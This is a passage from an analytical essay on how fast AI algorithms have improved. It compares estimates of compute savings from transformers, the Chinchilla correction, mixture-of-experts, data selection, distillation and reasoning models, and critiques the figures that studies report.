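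Sanderson and colleagues also trained small versions of GPT-2 at two sizes for 50,000 steps, adding one of five methods at a time. They classify two of the methods as compute-dependent and the other three as compute-independent. The compute-dependent methods are multi-query attention, which reduces the memory that attention uses, and sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some of the earlier ones. FlashAttention, one of the compute-independent methods, does the same arithmetic in an order that suits the chip, so it saves time without reducing the number of operations.

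| Method | About 50 million parameters | About 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67x | 0.93x |
| Sparse attention | 0.52x | 0.96x |
| FlashAttention | 1.06x | 1.00x |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| The last three together | 3.48x | 1.80x |

The compute-dependent methods improve with model size, as the classification predicts, but only to about the level of the unmodified model. The experiment doesn't show that they produce large gains at larger sizes. The compute-independent methods don't fit their label well either, because their combined gain almost halves when the model roughly doubles in size. If that decline continued, they would help little in a large model. But two sizes can't establish a trend, and since the runs stopped at a twelfth of the usual training length, the difference may partly reflect how early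 in training each model was.

The published figures are also inconsistent. By the paper's definition, any method that reaches the unmodified model's final loss within 50,000 steps has a gain of at least 1. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418, against 3.542 without it, yet its gain is listed as 0.96x. Multi-query attention has the same problem by a smaller margin. Correcting this would help the paper's case for sparse attention, but the inconsistency makes the table hard to rely on.

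Josephson, one of the team, later put the historical share of compute-dependent advances at "perhaps ~99%" in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), but did not say how he arrived at the number. Multiplying the paper's estimates for each method and taking logarithms gives 86% to 89%, close to the 88% from MIT. The match is less impressive than it seems because the share depends on which methods are listed, and the transformer dominates both lists.

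### A mistake that became expensive

The Chinchilla correction is scale-dependent for a different reason from the transformer. It fixed an error that did more harm as compute grew. Under the rule from Kaplan and colleagues, a laboratory with ten times the compute would train a model about 5.5 times as large on 1.8 times the data. Under the later rule from Hoffmann and colleagues, it would increase both model size and data about 3.2 times. Over six tenfold increases in compute, the first rule multiplies the data by 34 and the second by 1,000.

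A laboratory that follows the older rule keeps shrinking the parameter term of the scaling law while the data term barely changes. Eventually most of the remaining loss comes from the data term, which a larger model cannot reduce. Gundlach and colleagues assumed the Chinchilla form of the law, calculated the loss that a laboratory would get from the older rule, and solved for the compute that would give the same loss with the right balance of parameters and data.

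As compute increases, the two rules first converge, give almost the same result over the range that Kaplan and colleagues tested, and then diverge, so the resulting gain isn't a simple power of compute. The gain stays below 10x across most of the range from 10^16 to 10^24 FLOP, compared with 1.25x to 1.6x in the calculation by Ho and colleagues. The larger estimate assumes that laboratories followed the older rule faithfully.

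Byrnes suggests that the error in balancing parameters and data lasted until 2022 because it cost little until training runs became very large, and because finding it took a set of expensive runs. Once the error became costly, researchers found it fairly soon. The gain from correcting it can't recur, because a laboratory that already balances parameters and data correctly has nothing more to gain from the rule, however much compute it adds.

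### The choice of reference algorithm

In the earlier example, the advantage of the same mixture-of-experts design grew 63% a year when measured against an LSTM but did not grow when measured against a dense transformer. Compute grows 4.1x a year, so the 63% follows if the advantage over an LSTM rises roughly as compute to the power 0.35 (4.1^0.35 is about 1.64).

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
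|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1 | 4.1 | 17 | 69 | 283 |
| Gain over an LSTM, relative to year 0 | 1 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 4.3 | 7.1 |
| Gain over a dense transformer | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A laboratory using this design appears to have made sevenfold algorithmic progress after four years without changing its code. If its compute had only doubled each year, the same design would have improved 27% a year relative to the LSTM, and with constant compute it would not have improved.

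It is not clear that this affects the regression by Ho and colleagues. A commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that the data include many transformers of different sizes and dates, so if later models were no better than earlier ones trained with the same compute, the regression should in principle show no progress. That holds if the equation has the correct scaling exponents. But the preferred equation gives recurrent networks and transformers the same exponents. If transformers improve faster with scale, the date term will include some of that advantage, because the large transformers are also the recent models. That may be why the version with separate exponents fitted slightly better.

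A comparison of progress before and after 2020 could show a slowdown even if the pace was steady, because the older sample mixes transformers with recurrent networks, while studies of newer models compare only transformers.

### What the old rate was a rate of

These results may mean that the eight-month halving came mainly from one invention, the transformer. Dividing the 3,360x by the transformer's 352x leaves about 9.5x between a 2017-style transformer and the best practice of 2023. Over six years that's 1.46x a year, or a halving of the required compute every 22 months. Byrnes, who says he is not remotely an expert, makes a similar guess for a longer period. He thinks the core learning algorithm has probably improved by less than 10x since 2018, about 30% a year, excluding the transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction.

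If so, the important break came around 2018, and a sensible baseline for later pre-training methods is closer to 1.5x a year than to the 2.8x implied by an eight-month halving time. A finding that transformers improved 3x a year after 2020 would then be evidence of a speed-up, though it would look like continuity against the 2.8x baseline. The 1.5x excludes data and tokenizers. It rises to about 1.9x with the rough values that Gundlach and colleagues take from the literature, which are 3x for data and 1.6x for tokenizers.

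The other reading is that the old rate of progress tracked the growth of compute and will continue for as long as compute grows. This is true of progress measured against an LSTM, but it is a poor guide to new models because no leading developer would otherwise be training an LSTM. If a laboratory already uses transformers, its training compute already accounts for the benefit of a larger run, so a forecaster who adds a scale-dependent gain counts that benefit twice.

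On both readings, measured progress slows sharply if training runs stop growing. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* tries to estimate the slowdown. On the figures in the paper's first version, progress from 2017 to 2025 was 21,400x at each year's compute but only 155x at a fixed 10^18 FLOP, which lengthens the doubling time from about 7 months to about 13. Even the slower rate comes almost entirely from the transformer. It may also be an overestimate, since the text of that first version gives only 20x at 10^18 FLOP over about a decade, a doubling time of more than two years.

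Forethought doesn't conclude that future progress at fixed compute must be slow, although the lower historical rate points that way. If each level of compute makes different methods worthwhile, the record at 10^18 or 10^22 FLOP is weaker evidence of what researchers will find at 10^27, and the next methods could be better or worse. Commenters under the laboratory's forum post, *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, disagreed about this too. Some took the small size of all the other gains as a sign of diminishing returns. Another asked how anyone could forecast from two large changes when a third might arrive. There have been too few large changes for the data to settle which view is right.

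Compute may also limit how quickly researchers discover such methods. In the first version of the paper, the transformer was only about six times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP, so a small experiment would have revealed little of its value at larger scales. A method with an even steeper slope could look harmful at small scales. Josephson reports Tom Davidson's objection that researchers can extrapolate from small runs, and that progress has not slowed even though fewer groups can afford runs at the frontier. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use hundreds of top-end chips. Both could be right, in which case the compute available for experiments matters more than the size of the largest run.

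Some people inside the industry believe that progress has sped up. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that a 2020 paper by his team had put algorithmic progress at 1.68x a year, and he guessed that the rate was now about 4x. Byrnes doubts the 4x figure because he suspects that it counts some hardware gains twice. If a company's utilisation falls from 60% to 40% of peak speed when it adds chips, and its engineers then restore it to 60%, the company may record a 1.5x algorithmic gain. An outsider would see only more compute at the same utilisation. The 1.68x figure is also a doubtful starting point. It means that the compute needed halves every 16 months, which is the rate Hernandez and Brown found for image classifiers in 2020, so the apparent acceleration may come from comparing vision with language.

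### Data, and everything after 2023

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same web text because losses on different texts aren't comparable. They ran no experiments on data quality, which may account for a large part of recent progress. Byrnes checked his own account against nanochat, a small open-source training project by Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, compared with about $43,000 for the original seven years earlier. Byrnes attributes a factor of 8 in that 600-fold fall to better data, 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms and 2.5 to engineering specific to the set-up.

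The split is a guess, which he presents only as plausible. But excluding hardware still leaves a hundredfold improvement at a fixed and fairly modest level of performance, or about 1.9x a year. That is hard to reconcile with very slow progress in small models unless much of the improvement came from data. The finding that small models gained little therefore applies to architectures and optimisers on a fixed text, and shouldn't be extended to everything a developer can improve.

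The experiments also cover only methods up to mid-2023. The totals include mixture-of-experts only as a flat 2x taken from the literature, which both Forethought and a commenter on the laboratory's forum post consider too low. Another commenter, under Byrnes's post, listed more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that the MIT study had not tested, including newer forms of attention, an optimiser called Muon and several kinds of reinforcement learning. A co-author of the study replied that the team knew of these techniques and thought them important, but had set out only to explain the estimate by Ho and colleagues, which ends in 2023.

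## Measured gains from methods introduced after 2020

Most of the methods that the retraining experiments left out fall into five categories: instruction tuning, mixture-of-experts, better data, distillation, and reinforcement learning for reasoning. Researchers have estimated the gains from all five, but in very different ways. Some trained models for the purpose, while others compared existing benchmark scores. Several of these gains would also not show up in the perplexity records behind the eight-month halving estimate.

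### Instruction tuning

A pre-trained model continues text. If a user types a question, the model may add more questions, because web pages often contain lists of them. Instruction tuning makes an answer the most likely continuation. It teaches the model few new facts, so how much it improves a test score depends on how far the untuned model's usual output was from what the test requires.

In 2023, Davidson and colleagues used only published results to estimate the gains from post-training enhancements. They looked for cases in which a model with an enhancement outscored a larger model without it, and often took the ratio of the two models' training compute as a lower bound on the gain. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-3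 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 20-fold. Most of the enhancements gave gains of more than fivefold, and the fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the compute used in the original training.

InstructGPT's estimated gain was 3,900x for following instructions and more than 130x on some other language benchmarks, but there was no gain on many others. These results vary too widely for a single multiplier to summarise. The tuning used about 0.31% of the training compute. The 3,900x figure is probably so large because scaling alone improves instruction following slowly.

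In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes lists this kind of training among changes that "efficiency" doesn't really describe. A commenter objected that a small tuned model can match a much larger untuned one, which is an efficiency gain. The commenter is right about benchmark scores, but the gain doesn't show up in perplexity on ordinary text, because tuning a model to answer questions doesn't help it predict web pages and can make it slightly worse at that.

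Leading developers adopted instruction tuning soon after InstructGPT, so it produced a one-time gain in performance. A comparison between a 2023 chat model and a 2026 one does not capture that gain, because both models have it. Refinements continued, and Davidson and colleagues expected researchers to keep improving and combining such methods, but could not tell how the gains combine or change with scale.

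Several of the early enhancements also improved accuracy by using more computation per answer. Asking a model to think step by step gave a gain of more than 9x on many benchmarks but took ten times the computation per answer. Using a verifier to pick the best of 100 candidate solutions gave a gain of more than 26x on a mathematics benchmark but took 200 times the computation. Reasoning models later used the same approach on a larger scale.

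### Mixture-of-experts

DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2024, has 671 billion parameters. Its router sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, plus one that all tokens share, so the model uses only about 37 billion parameters per token. The 6ND rule for estimating training compute includes only those parameters, so each token takes about as much compute as it would in a dense model one-eighteenth the size.

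Estimates of how much compute mixture-of-experts models save range from 2x to more than 40x. Gundlach and colleagues took 2x from earlier papers, and Byrnes suggested 3x after a commenter pointed out DeepSeek's refinements. Newer scaling studies report larger savings. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared a mixture-of-experts model with 0.85 billion active parameters to a dense model with 6.1 billion, both trained on the same trillion tokens. The two performed about equally well, so the mixture-of-experts model saved more than 7x. *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024) fitted curves to small runs and estimated a saving of 20x for a budget of 10^20 FLOP and above 40x for 10^25.

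The estimates vary partly because older models used a few large experts and newer ones use many small ones. They also vary because converting loss to compute turns a small difference in loss into a large multiplier. The 7x figure is the most direct of these measurements.

Even the steepest of these estimates implies little continuing growth. If the compute saving doubles between 10^20 and 10^25 FLOP, and training compute grows 4.1x a year, the doubling takes about eight years, which adds 9% a year. Mixture-of-experts therefore looks like a level shift, possibly a large one, that developers have extended by improving the routing. Perplexity captures the full gain because mixture-of-experts reduces the compute a model needs to learn to predict text.

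DeepSeek-V3 is a popular example of how much compute such methods can save. Josephson notes that its final training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800 chips, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million on the more powerful H100. But he also credits a memory-saving form of attention and lower-precision arithmetic, and the two companies used different data, so the elevenfold difference can't be attributed to mixture-of-experts alone.

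Mixture-of-experts models save compute but require more text. According to *Synthetic data powering pretraining*, a 2026 slide deck on how developers stretch limited data, the amount of text these models need grows with their total parameters, including the inactive ones, and repeating text harms them more than it harms dense models.

### Data selection and synthetic data

Training on spam, duplicates and garbled pages wastes compute. Early filters used simple rules to remove the worst pages. Newer collections contain only text that a trained classifier predicts will improve a model's results.

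Perplexity on a fixed text is a poor way to compare training datasets, because a model best predicts text that resembles its training data. A model trained on textbooks may answer science questions better than one trained on news and still predict news articles worse. Perplexity therefore reflects only part of the improvement from better data, so researchers use benchmark scores instead.

Gundlach and colleagues cite a large 2024 comparison, DataComp-LM, which claimed a tenfold efficiency gain for its own filtered collection. Most older web collections in that study were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, at compute budgets from 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP.

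In the broadest experiment, *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han chose one public model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and the collections from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. They trained models on combinations of recipe and collection at up to 10^19 FLOP and scored each model on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. Over the six years, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

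The title somewhat overstates the result. On a log scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the sum of the two gains. The gains also overlap. Multiplying them gives 44x, or about 1.9x a year, but moving from the 2019 recipe and data to the 2025 versions together reduced compute by only 1.57x a year, or about 15x in total. Patel and Han call the gains mostly independent because adding a model effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. But the effects on scores can be independent even if the compute savings are not, and the lower joint figure suggests that the compute savings overlap.

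They also warn that 10^19 FLOP is very small. Bad text harms a small model more than a large one, which has enough capacity to tolerate nearly anything. Strict filtering may also leave so little text that a large model has to train on it dozens of times. Many changes to models were meant to keep very large runs stable and affordable, and those benefits don't appear in a small run. At the frontier, improvements to data could easily matter less than improvements to models.

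The measured gains also depend on the choice of tests. Models trained on The Pile, a 2020 collection that includes research papers, computer code and patents, did worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText, probably because the ten benchmarks use ordinary English prose. The order might reverse on coding problems.

A commenter under Byrnes's post pointed out that Gopher, from 2021, matches two public model families from 2023 on a commonsense test with about a tenth of their compute. The commenter took this as a sign of unexplained algorithmic skill at DeepMind. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training data included about 20 times as much text from books. Either explanation fits the scores, so it is hard to tell whether algorithms or data made the difference.

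Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, which is text that a model writes or rewrites for training. Developers use it widely. Moonshot AI, for example, had a model rephrase knowledge and mathematics texts to train Kimi K2, and training on the rephrased texts reportedly worked better than repeating the originals. But estimates of the compute-equivalent gain from synthetic pre-training text are hard to find, and the reported improvement over repetition is not such an estimate.

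This gap in the evidence makes it hard to tell whether data can keep improving. The 12x gain came from choosing better subsets of roughly the same public web pages, and Patel and Han note that nobody can refine a fixed stock forever. Data selection has so far produced continuing gains, at 1.5x a year. Gains from data will continue only if synthetic text, or text that developers pay experts to write, adds information that filtering cannot.

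### Distillation

In ordinary pre-training, a model learns only which token came next in the text. A teacher model can give a student model a probability for every possible token, so the student also learns which other tokens would have fit. Even a student trained only on the teacher's written answers gets cleaner and more detailed worked examples than most web pages offer.

Davidson and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's explanations produced a gain of about 10x on a range of benchmarks. The fine-tuning took about 2.5% of the training compute. They based this estimate of the gain, like their others, on published scores rather than a controlled experiment.

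*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), a controlled study by Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, suggests that the gain from distillation shrinks as the student is trained with more compute. They fitted a student's loss as a function of its size, the amount of text it processed and the quality of its teacher. Distillation beats ordinary training only up to a certain amount of compute, which is higher for larger students. If a developer has to train a teacher for just one student, ordinary training is generally the better use of the compute.

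Suppose a distilled student model trained with 10^23 FLOP matches an ordinary model trained with 10^24, and the student's teacher took 10^25. The gain is 10x if the teacher's training compute is excluded, and 5x if that compute is divided among 100 such students. If the teacher has only one student, distillation uses about ten times as much compute as ordinary training.

A commenter and Byrnes disagreed about whether distillation is a one-time gain. The commenter argued that the first distilled models improved suddenly, but that later ones only keep pace with their teachers. Byrnes replied that a student of fixed size improves whenever its teacher does, so a developer can distil a better teacher into a smaller student and get the same scores. These claims are compatible because distillation itself gave student models a one-time gain and now passes on improvements that come from other sources.

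Perplexity can reflect gains from distillation when the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities on general text, but it may not when the student trains on the teacher's answers to questions. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their perplexity dataset in any case.

### Reasoning models and the tenfold estimate

Reinforcement learning for reasoning changes which chains of thought a model tends to write. In a common version, the model writes 16 answers to a problem, and a program checks each one. If four are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct answer scores 0.75 above average and each wrong one 0.25 below. Training then makes the tokens in the better answers more likely. If all 16 fail, they all score the same, so the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore requires a pre-trained model that can already sometimes succeed.

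In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated how much more pre-training compute an ordinary model would need to match a reasoning model. They fitted an S-shaped curve of benchmark score against pre-training compute to one developer's models, found the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score, and divided it by the compute of that model's ordinary counterpart. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, OpenAI's o1 gained about 9x over GPT-4o. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the training compute.

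Ho and Berg repeated this on two mathematics benchmarks and for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They assumed that model was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. Their central estimate is about 10x, with a range of 1x to 100x.

At the old rate of 2.83x a year, a 10x gain equals ln 10 / ln 2.83, or about 2.2 years of progress, with a range of zero to 4.4 years. The same gain equals 5.1 years at the slower rate of 1.57x that Patel and Han measured, and 6.1 years at the 1.46x that the retraining experiments imply for transformers after 2017.

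In its summary of the post, Epoch AI says that reasoning was as big an improvement as the transformer, at least on some benchmarks. This is true if the transformer's gain was 9.6x, as estimated in Ho's earlier regression, but not if it was as large as the much higher figures extrapolated from the retraining experiments.

The estimate could be too low or too high. OpenAI's later models in the curve had better algorithms as well as more compute, so the curve rises faster than it would from compute alone. This understates the extra compute needed to reach a given score, and so understates the gain. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet included improvements other than reasoning, its estimated gain is too high. Few developers had released enough comparable models to fit a curve. DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model R1 were unusable as a pair, partly because V3 had learned from an early version of R1.

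The gain was fairly broad. Among the benchmarks with scores for both kinds of model, about 10% showed essentially no improvement, and most of the rest improved by more than five percentage points. Reasoning helped a lot in competition mathematics but hardly at all in creative writing or in guessing where a photograph was taken. Ho and Berg note that benchmark designers favour questions whose answers are easy to check, and these questions are also the easiest to train on.

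### What longer answers cost

Training accounts for only part of the compute a reasoning model uses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated two to three times as much text as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extended thinking turned off, and turning it on multiplied the output by another 10 to 20. Ho and Berg compared the two settings and attributed about half the gain to reasoning training and half to the extra thinking.

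In *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference*, Toby Ord (2025) objected that this attributes some of the benefit of longer answers to the training. He plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the length of its output and measured how far Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell below that line, which gives the improvement at a fixed answer length.

| Benchmark | Gain at fixed length | Further gain from longer answers | Share from length |
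|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The shares depend on a straight line fitted to scores that can't exceed 100%, though Ord says a curve leads to the same conclusion. They also don't imply that the training was unimportant. Ord credits it with teaching the model to use reasoning up to 30 times as long, so neither change would have produced most of the gain without the other.

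The compute used for longer answers can eventually offset what a reasoning model saves in training, as a rough calculation shows. If a developer could match the reasoning model by training an ordinary model with ten times the original model's compute, the Chinchilla rule implies that this larger model would have about 3.2 times as many parameters and use about 3.2 times as much compute per token. The reasoning model takes 1.2 times the original training compute but uses 30 times as much compute per answer. Once it has used about ten times the original training compute on answering questions, its total compute exceeds what the larger model would have used. This assumes long reasoning on every question, and giving short answers to easy questions would postpone that point.

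Some researchers have tried to directly measure progress in accuracy per unit of inference compute. Prucs, Csutora and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*, ran 19 open models on five mathematics and science benchmarks. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of compute and then levelled off, at under 10^16 FLOP per question on the easier benchmarks and at higher compute on the hard ones. Mixture-of-experts models were generally the most accurate for a given amount of compute. Nearly all the models used more compute on questions they got wrong than on those they got right.

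Prucs and colleagues also report that efficiency rose from mid-2023 to mid-2025. But they define efficiency as average accuracy divided by the logarithm of the compute per question, so using much more compute barely lowers it. A model that scores 60% with 10^15 FLOP has the same efficiency as one that scores 64% with 10^16. The reported rise is mostly a rise in accuracy, so its rate isn't comparable to the old one.

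### Returns to more reinforcement learning

Reasoning would keep producing gains if developers kept finding better ways to make models reason. Spending more compute on the same method would also raise scores, but would not count as algorithmic progress.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, separated the two in experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tracked its pass rate, R, on 1,000 problems held back from training:

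R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute that produces half the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, nine times C_mid produces 90% of the gain, and 99 times C_mid produces 99%. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the paper's largest run closely predicted the pass rate over the next 50,000.

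Most design choices changed only how fast the model approached its performance ceiling, but a few changed the ceiling. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Some methods that led at small compute budgets fell behind at large ones, as some architectures do in pre-training. Better recipes therefore produce further algorithmic gains, at least on this kind of problem. However, Khatri and colleagues measure compute in GPU-hours, so a set-up that reduces the chips' idle time looks more efficient even if it doesn't reduce the number of operations.

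More compute alone brings slower returns. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates from OpenAI's published charts that matching the gain from 100 times the inference compute typically takes 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute. *How well does RL scale*, the online version, reports that o1 and o3 scores on a mathematics competition rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in compute, or roughly 15 points for each factor of ten.

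Developers could make such large increases because they started with so little reinforcement learning compute. Khatri and colleagues note that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero took 3.75% as much compute as its pre-training. It could grow about 27-fold before using as much compute as pre-training, which would add around 21 points on Ord's slope. Any further increase would require a larger total budget. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies to Ord that the data on scaling reinforcement learning are limited, and that the cost of reaching a given capability falls quickly anyway.

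The gain from reinforcement learning also depends on the starting model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) splits fixed compute budgets between pre-training and reinforcement learning in very small models. At low budgets, nearly all the compute should go to pre-training, because reinforcement learning can't make up for a weak starting model. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rises from 5% to 32% as the budget grows. In the larger models tested, more reinforcement learning kept raising the chance of a correct first answer but hardly changed the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts.

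A model that solves a problem on 0.3% of attempts will almost always fail on the first try, but it has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts. Reinforcement learning can turn that rare success into a common one, which makes the model far more useful without enlarging the set of problems it can solve.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning usually made models better at answering mathematics problems on the first attempt but reduced the number they solved within 1,024 attempts. On a planning task that the base model rarely solved, first-attempt success rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and success within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. The paper also compared 16 answers to each of 240 questions before and after training. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, though 12.7% of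 the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the base model's 16. The base model may already have been capable of these strategies, since a sample of 16 could easily miss a rare one.

The move to reasoning models therefore looks like a level shift followed by a period of unusually fast growth. Better training methods could sustain part of that growth. But the growth that came from scaling up a tiny amount of reinforcement learning compute cannot last, and each further gain from longer answers takes more compute than the one before.

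### When no equivalent amount of compute exists

For some tasks, there may be no amount of pre-training that would match a reasoning model, which would leave the compute-equivalent gain undefined. This problem has both a mathematical and a practical version. Ho and Berg acknowledge the practical one in a footnote, which says there isn't enough text for a run many orders of magnitude larger than today's.

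Suppose the score from pre-training alone follows M / (1 + (C₀/C)^k), where M is the highest score pre-training can reach. An ordinary model scores 40%, and its reasoning counterpart scores 80%. With k set at an invented value of 0.5, the gain depends on M as follows.

| Highest score from pre-training alone | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| 100% | 36x |
| 90% | 100x |
| 85% | 324x |
| 80% or less | Undefined |

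The two models' scores are the same in every row. Only the assumed ceiling differs, and researchers can't observe it because nobody has trained an ordinary model large enough to reach it. The estimate of 10x is most reliable on benchmarks where larger ordinary models were still improving steadily, and least meaningful on the long proofs and programming tasks for which people most value reasoning models. The same difficulty arises within reinforcement learning. If one recipe levels off at a pass rate of 0.52 and another at 0.61, the weaker recipe can't reach 0.55 with any amount of compute.

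A fixed multiplier such as 10x can therefore describe a gain on a particular test at a particular score, but not the total contribution of reasoning to progress. The best available measurements, given below, are subject to that limit.

| Method | How it saves compute or adds capability | Best measured gain, and how researchers got it | Does perplexity on fixed text register it? |
|---|---|---|---|
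| Instruction tuning | Makes useful answers the likeliest output | Over 3,900x for following instructions, none on many other tests; comparison of published scores | No |
| Mixture-of-experts | Uses a small part of the network on each token | Over 7x; one sparse and one dense model trained on the same text | Yes |
| Data selection | Spends compute on more useful text | 12x from 2019 to 2025; yearly text collections compared in runs of up to 10^19 FLOP | Partly |
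| Synthetic data | Adds rewritten or newly generated text | No reliable figure for pre-training | Partly |
| Distillation | Gives the student more information per example | About 10x on a range of benchmarks; comparison of published scores | Partly |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | Makes successful chains of thought more likely and longer reasoning useful | About 10x, range 1x to 100x; curves fitted to benchmark scores | No |

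## Compute needed to reach a fixed capability since 2020

Because perplexity misses much of the gain from these newer methods, recent studies use benchmark scores or prices instead. Most estimate how quickly the resources needed to reach a given score fall. Most of their results are higher than the 2.83x a year from the perplexity regression, and some are far higher. But the main estimates use models released since 2023, and there are no estimates made the same way for an earlier period to compare them with.

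### One scale for many benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single capability scale using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks, the same approach that underlies the ECI. They then related each model's capability, C_m, to its training compute, F:

C_m = k · log F + b

Here k is how much capability a model gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

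The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. Meta trained each generation with one recipe at several sizes, so differences within a generation should come from compute alone. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. The required compute therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

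This result depends heavily on k. The best models gained about 0.55 capability units a year, which at a k of 0.168 is equivalent to using 26 times as much compute each year. Growth in actual training compute accounted for about 4.5x of that, leaving 6x for algorithms and data. But k was only 0.12 for the Llama 3.1 models. At that value, the same gain is equivalent to 98x, leaving about 22x for algorithms and data. At Llama 2's value of 0.20, the remainder is 3.5x. The published range of 1x to 50x comes mostly from this disagreement between three small families of models. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 value but had no strong reason to drop it.

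Other reasonable choices move the estimate almost as much. Estimating k from every model with known compute gives 0.22 and a rate of 2.7x a year (95% interval 1.1x to 6.5x). This rate is probably too low, because newer models have better algorithms as well as more compute, and the fit attributes the gains from both to compute. A regression that includes the release date gives 20x (7x to 40x), which implies a k of about 0.12. Adding the date nearly halves the estimated effect of compute. The perplexity regression also had difficulty separating the effects of compute and time.

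The estimate also depends on the choice of models, because a developer can reach the top of the capability scale by spending a lot of compute on mediocre algorithms. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the highest b instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose from 6x to 9x, with a range of 3x to 40x.

They also matched models directly by dividing the scale into ten overlapping bands and looking for later models that reached the same band with less compute. The rates ranged from 2x to 400x a year, with a median of about 10x. This method can give absurd rates when the models were released close together. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Projected over a year, that would be a 5^12-fold improvement, or about 244 million times.

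### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used direct matching as his main method in December 2025. He took compute estimates from Epoch AI's database and scores from the Intelligence Index, which the company Artificial Analysis calculates by averaging ten benchmarks. At each of twelve score thresholds, he selected the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute. Epoch AI's newsletter post lists his median rate of 16x a year. A weighted average of the twelve slopes gave 57x, which he rounded to 60x.

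The slopes range from 2.1x to about 30,000x a year. The steepest begins with Grok 3 in February 2025. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed the same threshold with far less estimated compute. Algorithms can't have improved that much in a week. Still, excluding both Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model only lowers the weighted average to 44x, and the median stays at 16x.

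These rates measure catch-up progress, the fall in compute needed to match a score after a model first reaches it. The first model often uses more compute than the best available methods require, so the rates can overstate how fast those methods improve. Suppose the best methods improve 3x a year, and the first model to reach some score uses 10^25 FLOP, four times what they required at the time. A year later, an efficient developer can match the score with a twelfth of the compute. Of that 12x fall, a factor of 3 comes from better methods and a factor of 4 from the first model's inefficiency.

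The 12x figure for catch-up is the one to use when estimating when smaller developers will be able to afford a capability. The 3x figure measures frontier progress, which is how much more a training run of a given size can achieve because algorithms have improved. Catch-up could instead be slower than frontier progress if better algorithms mainly helped very large runs.

Distillation can speed up catch-up, because the usual compute figures leave out the teacher model's compute. Epoch AI's newsletter post gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. But it is less clear that distillation drives the recent estimates. When Ho and colleagues put distilled models back into their data, their central rate fell from 6x to 5x. Developers often don't disclose distillation, though, so the main sample may already have included some distilled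 models.

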